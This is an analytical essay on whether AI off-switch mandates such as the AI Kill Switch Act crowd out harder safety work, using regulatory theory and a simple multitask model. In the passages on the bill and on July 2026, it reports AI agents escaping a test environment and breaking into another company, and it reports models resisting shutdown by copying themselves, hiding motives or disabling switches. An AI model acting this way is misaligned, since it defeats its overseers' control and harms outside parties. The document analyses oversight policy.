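# Compliance checkbox effects: how mandated safety features can crowd out harder safety work

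## What the worry is and what would count as evidence

A compliance checkbox effect occurs when a law requires a particular safety feature, and firms and their auditors focus on it while neglecting safety work that is harder to inspect. Scholars of regulation have described versions of the effect in nuclear power, employment law and auditing since the late 1970s. The same concern now arises for artificial intelligence because legislators have begun to propose rules that specify a particular device.

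The safety feature in question is the off-switch, a technical means of stopping an AI model or cutting off access to it. One proposal to require it is the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems keep a working means of slowing, suspending or stopping them, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

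Suppose a rule of this kind is in force, and a developer is deciding how its safety engineers will spend the next year. The off-switch is easy to inspect. An auditor can ask for a demonstration, watch the model stop responding, and write down how long it took. Much other safety work is harder to inspect, and three kinds matter most here.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing, and why, by studying its internal workings. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody wrote down what any of them stand for, so researchers have to infer the computation from the numbers. Their results are partial, and auditors have no obvious pass mark for judging them.

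A capability limit is a decision not to build, release or enable a dangerous ability in a model. For instance, a developer might remove training data that would help a model design a pathogen. Good work of this kind leaves outsiders very little to look at, because a firm that held an ability back looks much like one that never had it.

Environment hardening means securing the computers, networks and permissions a model works with, so that misbehaviour can do little harm. An auditor can check some of this, such as who holds which password and which machines can reach the internet. But nobody has a complete list of the ways out of a computer network, so a network can pass every check and still have a way out that nobody tested.

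An off-switch helps only after somebody has noticed trouble, and only if the harm is slow enough to interrupt. Interpretability may help people notice trouble, while capability limits and environment hardening reduce the damage a model can do before anyone uses the switch. The worry is that a rule requiring an off-switch could draw so much effort away from this work that a developer who complied in full would end up less safe than before. This is a claim about how firms behave, and it could easily be false.

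### Three kinds of rule

The worry is mainly about named-feature mandates, which are rules that require a specific device or procedure, whatever result it achieves. The off-switch rule is an example. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call this technology-based regulation and compare it with two alternatives. They sort rules by whether the law intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its activity produces outputs, which include accidents and pollution as well as goods. Named-feature mandates apply to the acting stage.

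A performance standard sets a result to be achieved and leaves the method open. For example, an employer can meet a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical with better ventilation, a sealed process or a different chemical. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces the idea back at least to the Code of Hammurabi.

A management-based rule applies to planning, requiring a firm to analyse its own risks and to plan and document how it controls them. Coglianese and Lazer's leading example is the food safety system that the U.S. Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant must identify what could contaminate the food at every stage of production. It then picks the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check, and records what it did when a check failed. The department publishes guides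 with examples, but the plant chooses the limits and the equipment. A law that required AI developers to write safety cases would also be management-based. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

In Coglianese and Lazer's account, the kind of rule that suits an industry depends on two things. A performance standard can work if the regulator can easily measure the harm or a good proxy for it. A named-feature mandate can work if firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, because the regulator can then find a device that suits nearly all of them. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. Advanced AI seems to fit that description, since its methods change from month to month and the catastrophes legislators most fear are too rare to measure.

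Management-based rules can become checkboxes as easily as rules that mandate a device. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, which a state-authorised planner must certify, but it does not require them to carry out the plan.

Coglianese and Lazer also state the crowding-out worry almost in passing. They write that firms required to invest in a particular pollution control technology may come to rely on it and pass over changes to the manufacturing process that would have cut the pollutant at its source. They don't measure how often this happens. Much of the older literature likewise describes a plausible mechanism without showing how common it is.

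### Where the worry comes from

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, faulted the nuclear industry for its preoccupation with meeting regulations. It warned in its recommendations that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". The commission still called for strict standards from a new regulatory agency, and it wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well. Its report covers one industry after one accident, and it can't show what the same companies would have done under fewer regulations.

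Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organisations and law, studied how employers responded to U.S. civil rights law, which banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it and left them to work out what compliance meant. Her 1992 article, as summarised by the podcast Talking About Organizations in *Organizations and Law*, found that employers tend to respond to a law by creating new offices and posts when the law is ambiguous, concerns procedures, and is weakly enforced. This is symbolic compliance, a visible structure that signals obedience whether or not it reduces the underlying problem. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors found that employers believed a grievance procedure would protect them from liability, regardless of whether it reduced discrimination. This belief became true where courts came to accept the procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, as some did.

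Unlike civil rights law, an off-switch rule leaves little doubt about what to build. The ambiguity is in what counts as a working switch, such as whether it must stop copies of the model on customers' machines or work at three in the morning with half the staff away. If the law leaves such questions open, Edelman's argument implies that firms will answer them and that regulators may adopt those answers.

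Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds the same pattern across several fields of U.S. law, from environmental protection to health care. The law in these fields reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance structure, but Krawiec argues that there is little evidence that such structures reduce prohibited conduct. The finding applies only partly to engineered devices, because anyone with access to a switch can test it, while it is hard to tell whether an ethics programme prevented a fraud.

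*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, gives the broadest version of this worry. It examines how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power argues that as political demands for accountability grew, organisations recast their performance in forms that an auditor could check, and the public came to expect more of audits than they could deliver.

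*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics' charge that *The Audit Society* tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because the effect is already visible in them. The objection applies to this whole line of work. Someone who studies only disasters at firms with a box-ticking culture will find box-ticking before every disaster, but will learn nothing about firms that ticked the same boxes and had no disaster, or about firms where a required device prevented one.

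### Four explanations for the same scene

An investigator who visits an AI developer after a serious accident might find that the off-switch has a current certificate and the interpretability team has only two people. At least four different things could have led to this, and they call for different remedies. The investigator can't yet conclude that the certificate explains the size of the team.

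The checkbox worry is about crowding out, which means the mandate causes the firm to do less other safety work than it would have done without the mandate. In this case, the interpretability team would have been larger if the law had never passed.

Hollow compliance means that the required feature exists, at least on paper, but does not work when needed. If somebody pressed the shutdown switch and the model kept running, the team's size may have had nothing to do with the accident. Engineers express this weakness as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective device does not work when needed. An investigator can estimate it by running unannounced trials. If a switch fails in one of every twenty, the probability is about 5%.

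False assurance means that people relax other precautions because they believe a safety feature, such as an off switch, protects them. This can happen even if the switch works perfectly, and even if it is voluntary, since a law is only one possible source of the belief. Evidence for false assurance has to show what people thought and did. It could include minutes of a meeting at which managers dropped a test because the model "can always be turned off", or interviews with the staff who were on duty.

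Some neglect of harder safety work would have happened without the mandate. Interpretability is slow and expensive, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the firm that pays for it. A developer may therefore keep only two interpretability researchers with or without the mandate. If so, repealing the mandate would add no researchers and would remove the safety feature it requires.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and one can contribute to another. If managers cut the interpretability budget because they trust the switch, false assurance has led to crowding out. But the explanations require different evidence. An investigator can establish hollow compliance by testing the device, and can find false assurance in records of what people believed and decided. Showing crowding out requires an estimate of what the same firms would have done without the law. If that estimate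 matches what they did, the neglect would have happened anyway.

Whether a law crowded out harder safety work depends on how much of that work developers would have done without it. A rise or fall after the law passes is not enough to show this. Suppose a group of developers employs 40 people on interpretability, capability limits and environment hardening before an off-switch law. Two years later, it employs 50 on that work and 20 on the switch. Over the same two years, a similar group in a country without the law goes from 40 to 60 people on the same work. If the two groups would otherwise have grown alike, the law left the first group with 10 fewer people on harder work than it would have had, even though the number rose.

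Such a comparison would need data on spending or staff hours by type of work, for some years before and after the rule took effect. A single total for "safety" is no use, because it includes the required feature. The data would also have to cover firms that were too small for the rule to apply, were in another jurisdiction, or came under the rule later. Where no such firms exist, budgets and hiring plans that a firm drew up before anyone expected the law are a good substitute. A later repeal would provide another test, because harder safety work should recover if the rule had been crowding it out.

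Displacement is hard to measure even with good data. Firms often prepare for a law before it takes effect, so the "before" figures may already include some of the response. A disaster can prompt both the law and a burst of voluntary safety spending, which then hides any displacement. Once a law rewards work with a particular label, firms have a reason to relabel existing work, so an engineer who used to do "network security" may appear in the accounts under "shutdown assurance" with no change in duties. In AI, a rule for the most powerful systems also covers only a handful of developers, and there are few others of similar size to compare them with.

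### The incentive argument

Economists have a reason to expect crowding out even among firms that act in good faith. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do several jobs but can measure only some of them. Its opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but measure curiosity and creative thinking badly. If pay depends on scores, a teacher with limited time has a reason to spend more of it on basic skills and less on the rest. Similarly, paying factory workers by the piece can raise output while quality falls and machines go without maintenance.

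How far this happens depends on the agent's costs. Let C₁₂ be how much doing more of the measured task raises the cost of a further unit of the unmeasured one. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and rewarding the measured task pulls effort away from the other. If it is negative, they are complements. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger.

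Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best not to reward a measurable task at all. They describe a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the owner does best to pay a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all his effort into speed. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of decent work without a specific payment for it, since otherwise there would be no unrewarded effort to lose.

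The homeowner chooses a rate of pay, whereas a legislature requires a set quantity and punishes firms that fall short. But the effect on the unmeasured task follows the same logic, as a simplified version shows.

Let a law require a firm to supply *a* units of the named feature. The firm then chooses how much harder safety work, *b*, to do on top, and picks the *b* that makes this expression as large as possible:

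*kb* − *b*²/2 − *gab*

The first term is the firm's gain from harder safety work, *k* per unit, which comes from fewer accidents, a better reputation or the convictions of its staff. The second term is the cost of that work, which rises faster as the firm does more of it. In the third term, each unit of the required feature adds *g* to the cost of each unit of harder work, so *g* corresponds to C₁₂. The cost of the feature itself does not appear because the law fixes *a*, so the firm pays that cost whatever *b* it chooses.

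One more unit of harder work brings in *k* and costs *b* + *ga*. The firm keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

*b* = *k* − *ga*

Suppose *k* is 10. With no law and none of the feature, the firm does 10 units of harder work, so *b* is 10. If the law then requires 8 units of the feature and *g* is 0.5, the firm gives up 0.5 × 8 = 4 units of harder work, and *b* drops to 6.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on the relative value of the harder work and the feature. If a unit of harder work is worth three units of the feature, total safety falls from 30 before the law to 8 + (3 × 6) = 26 after it. If the two are worth the same, total safety rises from 10 to 14. The law crowds out harder work in both cases, but it is still a good idea in the second. The table gives the results for other values of *g*.

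| Case | Harder work *b* | Total safety if a unit of harder work is worth 1 | Total safety if it is worth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No law | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Law, *g* = 1 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Law, *g* = 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| Law, *g* = 0 | 10 | 18 | 38 |
| Law, *g* = −0.5 | 14 | 22 | 50 |

Each unit of the feature adds 1 to total safety but removes *g* units of harder work, each worth *w*. The law therefore does net harm when *wg* is greater than 1. If *g* is 0.5, this happens when *w* is greater than 2. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model, the same condition determines when the principal would do better to discourage the measured task than to reward it, even though the task is useful in itself.

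The break-even ratio does not depend on how much of the feature the law requires. Above that ratio, a stricter mandate does more harm until there is no harder work left to displace, which happens at 20 units when *g* = 0.5. Further units of the feature only add safety, but if harder work is worth three times as much per unit as the feature, the law has to require 30 units to return safety to its level before the mandate.

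### What makes the two kinds of work compete

The sign of *g* is therefore the main thing to find out about any real mandate. It is positive when the required feature and the harder work draw on the same limited supply of staff, money or management attention. In the extreme case that Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse most closely, the agent's burden depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes the next hour harder by the same amount, whichever task it goes to. Here *g* = 1, and each unit of the feature displaces a full unit of harder work.

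Shared tools and knowledge lower *g*. To shut down a model reliably, a developer has to know every machine on which a copy is running and who has the credentials to start another. Environment hardening starts from much the same inventory of machines and credentials. A firm that builds this inventory to satisfy the off-switch rule has done part of the hardening work, and the rest becomes easier. With *g* at −0.5 in the example above, the mandate raises harder work from 10 to 14.

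One law could therefore affect different kinds of work differently. An off-switch rule may well help environment hardening. It could hurt interpretability if a firm reassigns researchers to build the switch, but have no effect on it if the firm uses infrastructure engineers who would never have done interpretability. In discussing job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this sort of separation, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another so that rewards for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. A firm can do the same with separate teams and ring-fenced budgets, though both teams still draw on the same company's money.

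Capability limits fit this account less well because their main cost is the revenue a firm gives up by not selling an ability, and a shortage of engineers has little effect on them. An off-switch could still weaken these limits if executives become more willing to release a risky ability because they think they can withdraw it later. The model represents this as a fall in *k*, the firm's own reason to do harder work.

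The simplified model assumes *k* is constant, which rules out false assurance. If confidence in the switch instead lowers *k* from 10 to 8, harder work falls to 8 even when *g* is zero and the two kinds of work share nothing. If *g* is 0.5 instead of zero, it falls to 4. A law can also raise *k*, for instance if the debate around it makes customers or insurers ask harder questions.

The model also assumes that the firm would have supplied none of the feature without the law, but many firms would have supplied some. If a developer already had 6 units and the law takes it to 8, harder work falls from 7 to 6, a loss of one unit instead of the four in the earlier example. A mandate that writes common practice into law therefore displaces little harder work. The model also assumes that the firm delivers all 8 units, so it leaves out hollow compliance, in which the firm might spend resources on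 the feature and get no safety from it.

The model also simplifies by adding up safety in units. Real safeguards depend on one another, and a switch is worth little if nobody can tell when to use it. In such cases, doing less of the harder work also makes the mandated feature less valuable, so the simple sum understates the loss. The model also covers only one firm at one point in time. Over a few years a firm can hire and train people, so a mandate that strains a fixed staff in its first year may displace much less of the harder work by its fifth.

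*g* is the amount of harder safety work lost for each unit of the required feature. All the numbers here are invented, but researchers could in principle measure *g* with the same data that would test for crowding out. In the staffing example, the law put 20 people on the off-switch and reduced other safety work by 10 people's worth, so *g* is 0.5 if the comparison group is a fair one.

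## Off-switch requirements in AI law

The AI Kill Switch Act resembles the off-switch rule in the worked example but differs in ways that affect how much other safety work it could displace. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from one of its tests and broken into another company's systems.

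In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and a member has to introduce it again.

### What the bill requires

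The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires a covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off users' access to the model, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that looks risky, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't explain how shutting the system down differs from stopping inference.

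The Department of Homeland Security would write the binding rule through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of enactment and update it every year. It must consider a graduated set of responses to a credible risk, including slowing the system down, reducing its computing power, restricting one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department only has to consider these responses, so the final rule could omit any of them. It must also weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

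Restricting a capability is similar to setting a capability limit, except that the company would act after releasing the model. Suppose a developer must be able to turn off a model's skill at finding security holes while leaving the rest of the model running. The developer first has to learn how to separate that skill from the others, which would also help it withhold the skill before release. If the final rule includes this measure, the mandate could make some capability limits easier to implement, which corresponds to a negative *g* in the earlier model.

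The bill covers a company that operates an AI system or a product that incorporates it, offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing at U.S. cloud prices. The department can revise these definitions annually. Under the current definitions, the bill appears not to cover a model used only inside the company that developed it, however powerful the model is, because it has no customers.

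The company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and any loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

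Once the department determines that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company has to preserve the model and records of its activity, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

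The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the lower maximum exceeds the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company at the revenue threshold earns from its system. The bill therefore gives companies a strong incentive to meet one measurable duty but none to do the harder safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts that the duty will displace the harder work if the two compete for the same resources.

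### What the bill leaves out

A company could comply with the whole bill without employing an interpretability researcher, withholding a dangerous ability before release, or securing the networks its models use. The bill doesn't require independent testing before release or a safety case.

It doesn't require routine tests of the off-switch or set a time limit for a shutdown either. The audit checks whether a company obeyed a particular order, so if the department never issues one, it may never inspect the switch. CISA could fill some of these gaps when it decides what maintaining the capability means. But its voluntary standards for shutting systems down are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule. Companies would have to settle many of the details themselves in the meantime, and Edelman's research suggests that regulators may later adopt their answers.

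Another clause weakens the incentive to test whether the switch works. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that tests its switch can therefore fix any fault it finds without fear of a fine, but the 30 days start only at discovery, and a company that never tests is unlikely to discover a fault. Read literally, the clause could even excuse a switch that failed during an emergency order if the company repaired it within the 30 days, so a company would risk little by complying only on paper.

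The reporting duty has a similar weakness. A developer can report only the concealment it notices, and noticing it may take interpretability and monitoring work that the bill doesn't require. Better tools would lead to more reports, closer attention from the department and perhaps a shutdown order, which could lower *k*, the company's own reason to do harder work. But *k* could also rise, because executives may prefer finding a problem early to facing a disaster and a $20 million daily penalty. It isn't clear from the bill's text which effect would be larger.

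The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, and the bill's definition of it requires a controlled environment. There is a good case for this exclusion, because companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report all the bad behaviour their testers provoked.

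But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in that preceded the bill began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill leaves unclear whether a test still counts as a test once the model has left the controlled environment. Timing may explain this gap, since the text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

### The shutdown of June 2026

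A mandate displaces little other work if companies already have most of what it requires, as at least one developer did. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export control law, which it had never before enforced against a live AI model, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

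Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic redeployed the models.

The table compares this episode with the four abilities in the bill.

| Ability in the bill | What the June shutdown showed |
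| --- | --- |
| Stop inference | Anthropic could stop serving customers; the episode did not test whether it could stop every copy running inside the company |
| End users' access | Anthropic did this worldwide |
| Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use | Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users |
| Shut the system down | The order concerned access, so it did not test this |

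So Anthropic could cut off customers' access broadly but lacked the finer control that the order called for. Other companies that sell models through hosted services can presumably shut those services down too, but one episode doesn't show how quickly or reliably they could do it. For a company in Anthropic's position, much of the bill's new cost would come from finer controls and incident reports.

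The June episode also involved models that did nothing to prevent the shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that some models have tried to avoid being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose article Small Wars Journal summarises, criticised the government for having a working kill switch but no standard for when to use it. It is legally unsettled whether letting someone abroad use a model over the internet counts as an export. The government and Anthropic also disputed the facts. The government claimed that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards and obtain a cyber weapon, while Anthropic described a narrow weakness that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared.

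His complaint is a reason to pass the Act even if the Act adds no new device. The bill would define the incidents that justify an order, require a proportionate response and allow an appeal. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June and July episodes, but neither fits the definitions neatly. The July break-in started in a test. In June, researchers found a way around a model's safeguards, which isn't obviously sabotage of a shutdown, mass harm, concealment or loss of control.

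### Which switch for which incident

A working off-switch may still be the wrong one for a particular incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes switches at several levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has precise and blunt options. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions may disrupt more unrelated activity.

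Their main example contrasts two incidents. In the first, a malicious person uses a commercial AI model, and the company can block the person's internet address, restrict access to the model, or block the software that connects the model to its tools. In the second, an AI agent escapes a contained environment without the company noticing. Stopping it may take several broader switches and coordination among the organisations that control them.

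Suppose the escaped agent has copied itself onto another company's servers. The developer can stop every copy on its own machines, but that one will keep running because the other company controls the off switch for its servers. Someone also has to find out which servers the copy is on. An auditor who watched the developer demonstrate all four abilities in the bill would learn little about how this incident would end.

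Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that an official who wants to order a shutdown first work out where the incident originates and the least disruptive way to halt it. The official also has to know who controls that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Finding the source takes monitoring and good records, which overlap with environment hardening. A regulator could test both the switch and the records with drills in which a company has to locate a model before stopping it.

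The distinction also helps in judging whether an emergency shutdown is feasible. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reported that one might not be technically possible. The June episode showed that a company can cut off its customers, but it's much less clear that anyone could reliably recall a model from machines its developer doesn't control.

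### Off-switches within broader rules

Other laws and proposals make the off-switch one duty among several. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of large models to take numerous steps before training, before release and during use, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. The kill switch was one of the steps required before training. The bill targeted catastrophic harms, such as those from mass-casualty weapons and from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing more than $500 million in damage.

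Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models. This objection to the bill's coverage applies at least as well to the AI Kill Switch Act, which has a similar cost threshold and imposes fewer duties.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. They must also be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Other articles add duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. But the EU has postponed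 the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is too early to tell whether the combination works.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is closer to a management-based rule. A company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The policy can include plans for switching the system off, but it can also become a document that nobody uses, like the toxics plans in Massachusetts.

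California has since moved towards a broader set of duties. Its law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026 and focuses largely on public reporting, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. In September, Newsom ordered experts to study further measures, including independent audits and an off-switch, but the order did not require an off-switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

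The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Rob Reich of Stanford University and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

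Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the state's own shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. These are recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

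The California plan would leave less room for crowding out than the federal bill. Testers would examine models before release, including the internal models that the federal bill appears to miss, and someone would have to verify the shutdown protocol before an emergency. A developer that put all its effort into the off switch could still fail the other tests. But this advantage depends on how well testers can judge the harder work. If they can measure network security but not interpretability, a company has a reason to shift effort from interpretability to network security.

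### Critics and supporters

Some of the bill's critics argue that an off-switch would create danger. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares it to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access. The article's author fears that attackers could use a mandatory AI off-switch to disable banks, power grids and water systems that depend on AI, and that this risk would lead foreign governments to avoid American systems.

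The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, as the author partly concedes. The chip exposed private messages, whereas an off-switch threatens the availability of a service. The bill also leaves the controls with the company and lets the department issue orders. Anthropic was able to cut off its customers in June without such a law. Still, if the bill led companies to build faster or more central shutdown controls, those controls would become more attractive to attackers. Environment hardening, which the bill doesn't require, would then matter more.

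The CyberScoop author would prefer mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These are closer to the harder safety work, and the author may be right that they would reduce risk more. But the article doesn't show that the Act would lead companies to do less of this work, and Congress could pass both the Act and these measures.

Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), another opinion article, argues that scenarios in which an AI system locks out its operators and attacks infrastructure are science fiction and a poor basis for policy. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals leave unclear who would use a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The federal bill partly answers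 this by naming the officials and the incidents, but the CSET analysis shows that much about what to turn off is still undecided.

Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist and the chief executive of Disaster Avoidance Experts, comes closest to raising the worry that other safety work will be neglected. In *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (CalMatters, 2026), he welcomes the state's plans for audits and an off-switch but wants regulators to give equal attention to delegated authority, meaning the permissions and decision-making power that people give an AI system so that it can act without approval for every step. Limiting those permissions is part of environment hardening. He presents these limits as an addition to the off-switch and doesn't predict that the switch would displace them.

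Several supporters also call the Act a beginning. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Connor Leahy, the U.S. executive director of ControlAI, called it "a great step in the right direction" and added that addressing the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI requires more work. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called it an important step. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability.

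Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, made a different argument in the same announcement. He compared off-switches to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products sooner and in "higher-stakes markets". Beall sees this as a reason to support the bill, but these releases could also do harm if the switch gives developers false assurance. Whether the public is safer depends on how much the switch reduces the harm from each failure and how many more failures the faster release causes.

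### Whether an easy rule weakens support for harder ones

An off-switch law could also crowd out other legislation. If voters or politicians believe it has dealt with the danger, they may lose interest in rules on testing, security or dangerous capabilities.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein studied a similar worry about climate policy in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). The hard policy was a carbon tax, which is effective but visibly costs people money. The easy one was a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing any options. It would make renewable electricity the default for households and let them opt out.

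The researchers ran six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking. They compared support for the tax when it was the only policy on offer with support when the nudge was also available. Offering the nudge reduced support for the tax, even though a government could adopt both and the nudge promised much smaller benefits. The researchers suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without considerable cost.

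The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Support for the nudge did not fall. This suggests that supporters can promote an easy rule, such as an off-switch requirement, without undermining harder ones if they are frank about how little it does. Leahy's statement is franker about the bill's limits than the announcement that contains it, which presents the bill as a response to problems that its definitions may not cover.

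The experiments are only indirect evidence about AI law. They recorded what people preferred in one sitting, whereas legislators negotiate for months and return to a subject after each incident. An off-switch mandate with daily fines is also a heavier intervention than a default electricity plan. And a first law can help later ones, for instance by providing an agency with staff who understand the technology.

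Lawmakers have so far kept pursuing harder proposals alongside the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, and other lawmakers used the July break-in to argue for wider regulation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, Broadband Breakfast reports. This is some evidence against a strong crowding-out effect, but nobody knows how much support those proposals would have had without the off-switch bill.

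A federal law can also displace more demanding rules by overriding state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that keeps the more protective state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act has no general clause overriding state AI rules, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling, so the California proposals could survive if his Act passes.

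### Whether anyone can measure the effect yet

No off-switch rule has been in force long enough to measure its effect on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The federal Act is still a bill, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, and California's latest plan is a set of recommendations. Montana's law is in force, but it covers AI in critical infrastructure and is too recent to provide much evidence about long-term spending. The June order lasted less than a month and required Anthropic to cut off access, so it can't show how a permanent mandate would change a safety budget.

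If Congress passes the Act, researchers could use its revenue threshold and annual revisions to find companies to compare. However, a company with slightly less than $500 million in revenue from its model may have little in common with the largest developers.

The bill would also make the data hard to get. Federal and state freedom-of-information laws wouldn't cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, and companies wouldn't have to report spending or staff hours on different kinds of safety work. Congress could add that requirement and let independent researchers use the figures under confidentiality rules. Congress would need to start collecting the figures before the Act passed, because the binding rule is due only 90 days after passage.

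## The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. No law then required OpenAI to have an off-switch, so the incident shows which safeguards a leading developer maintained without a mandate.

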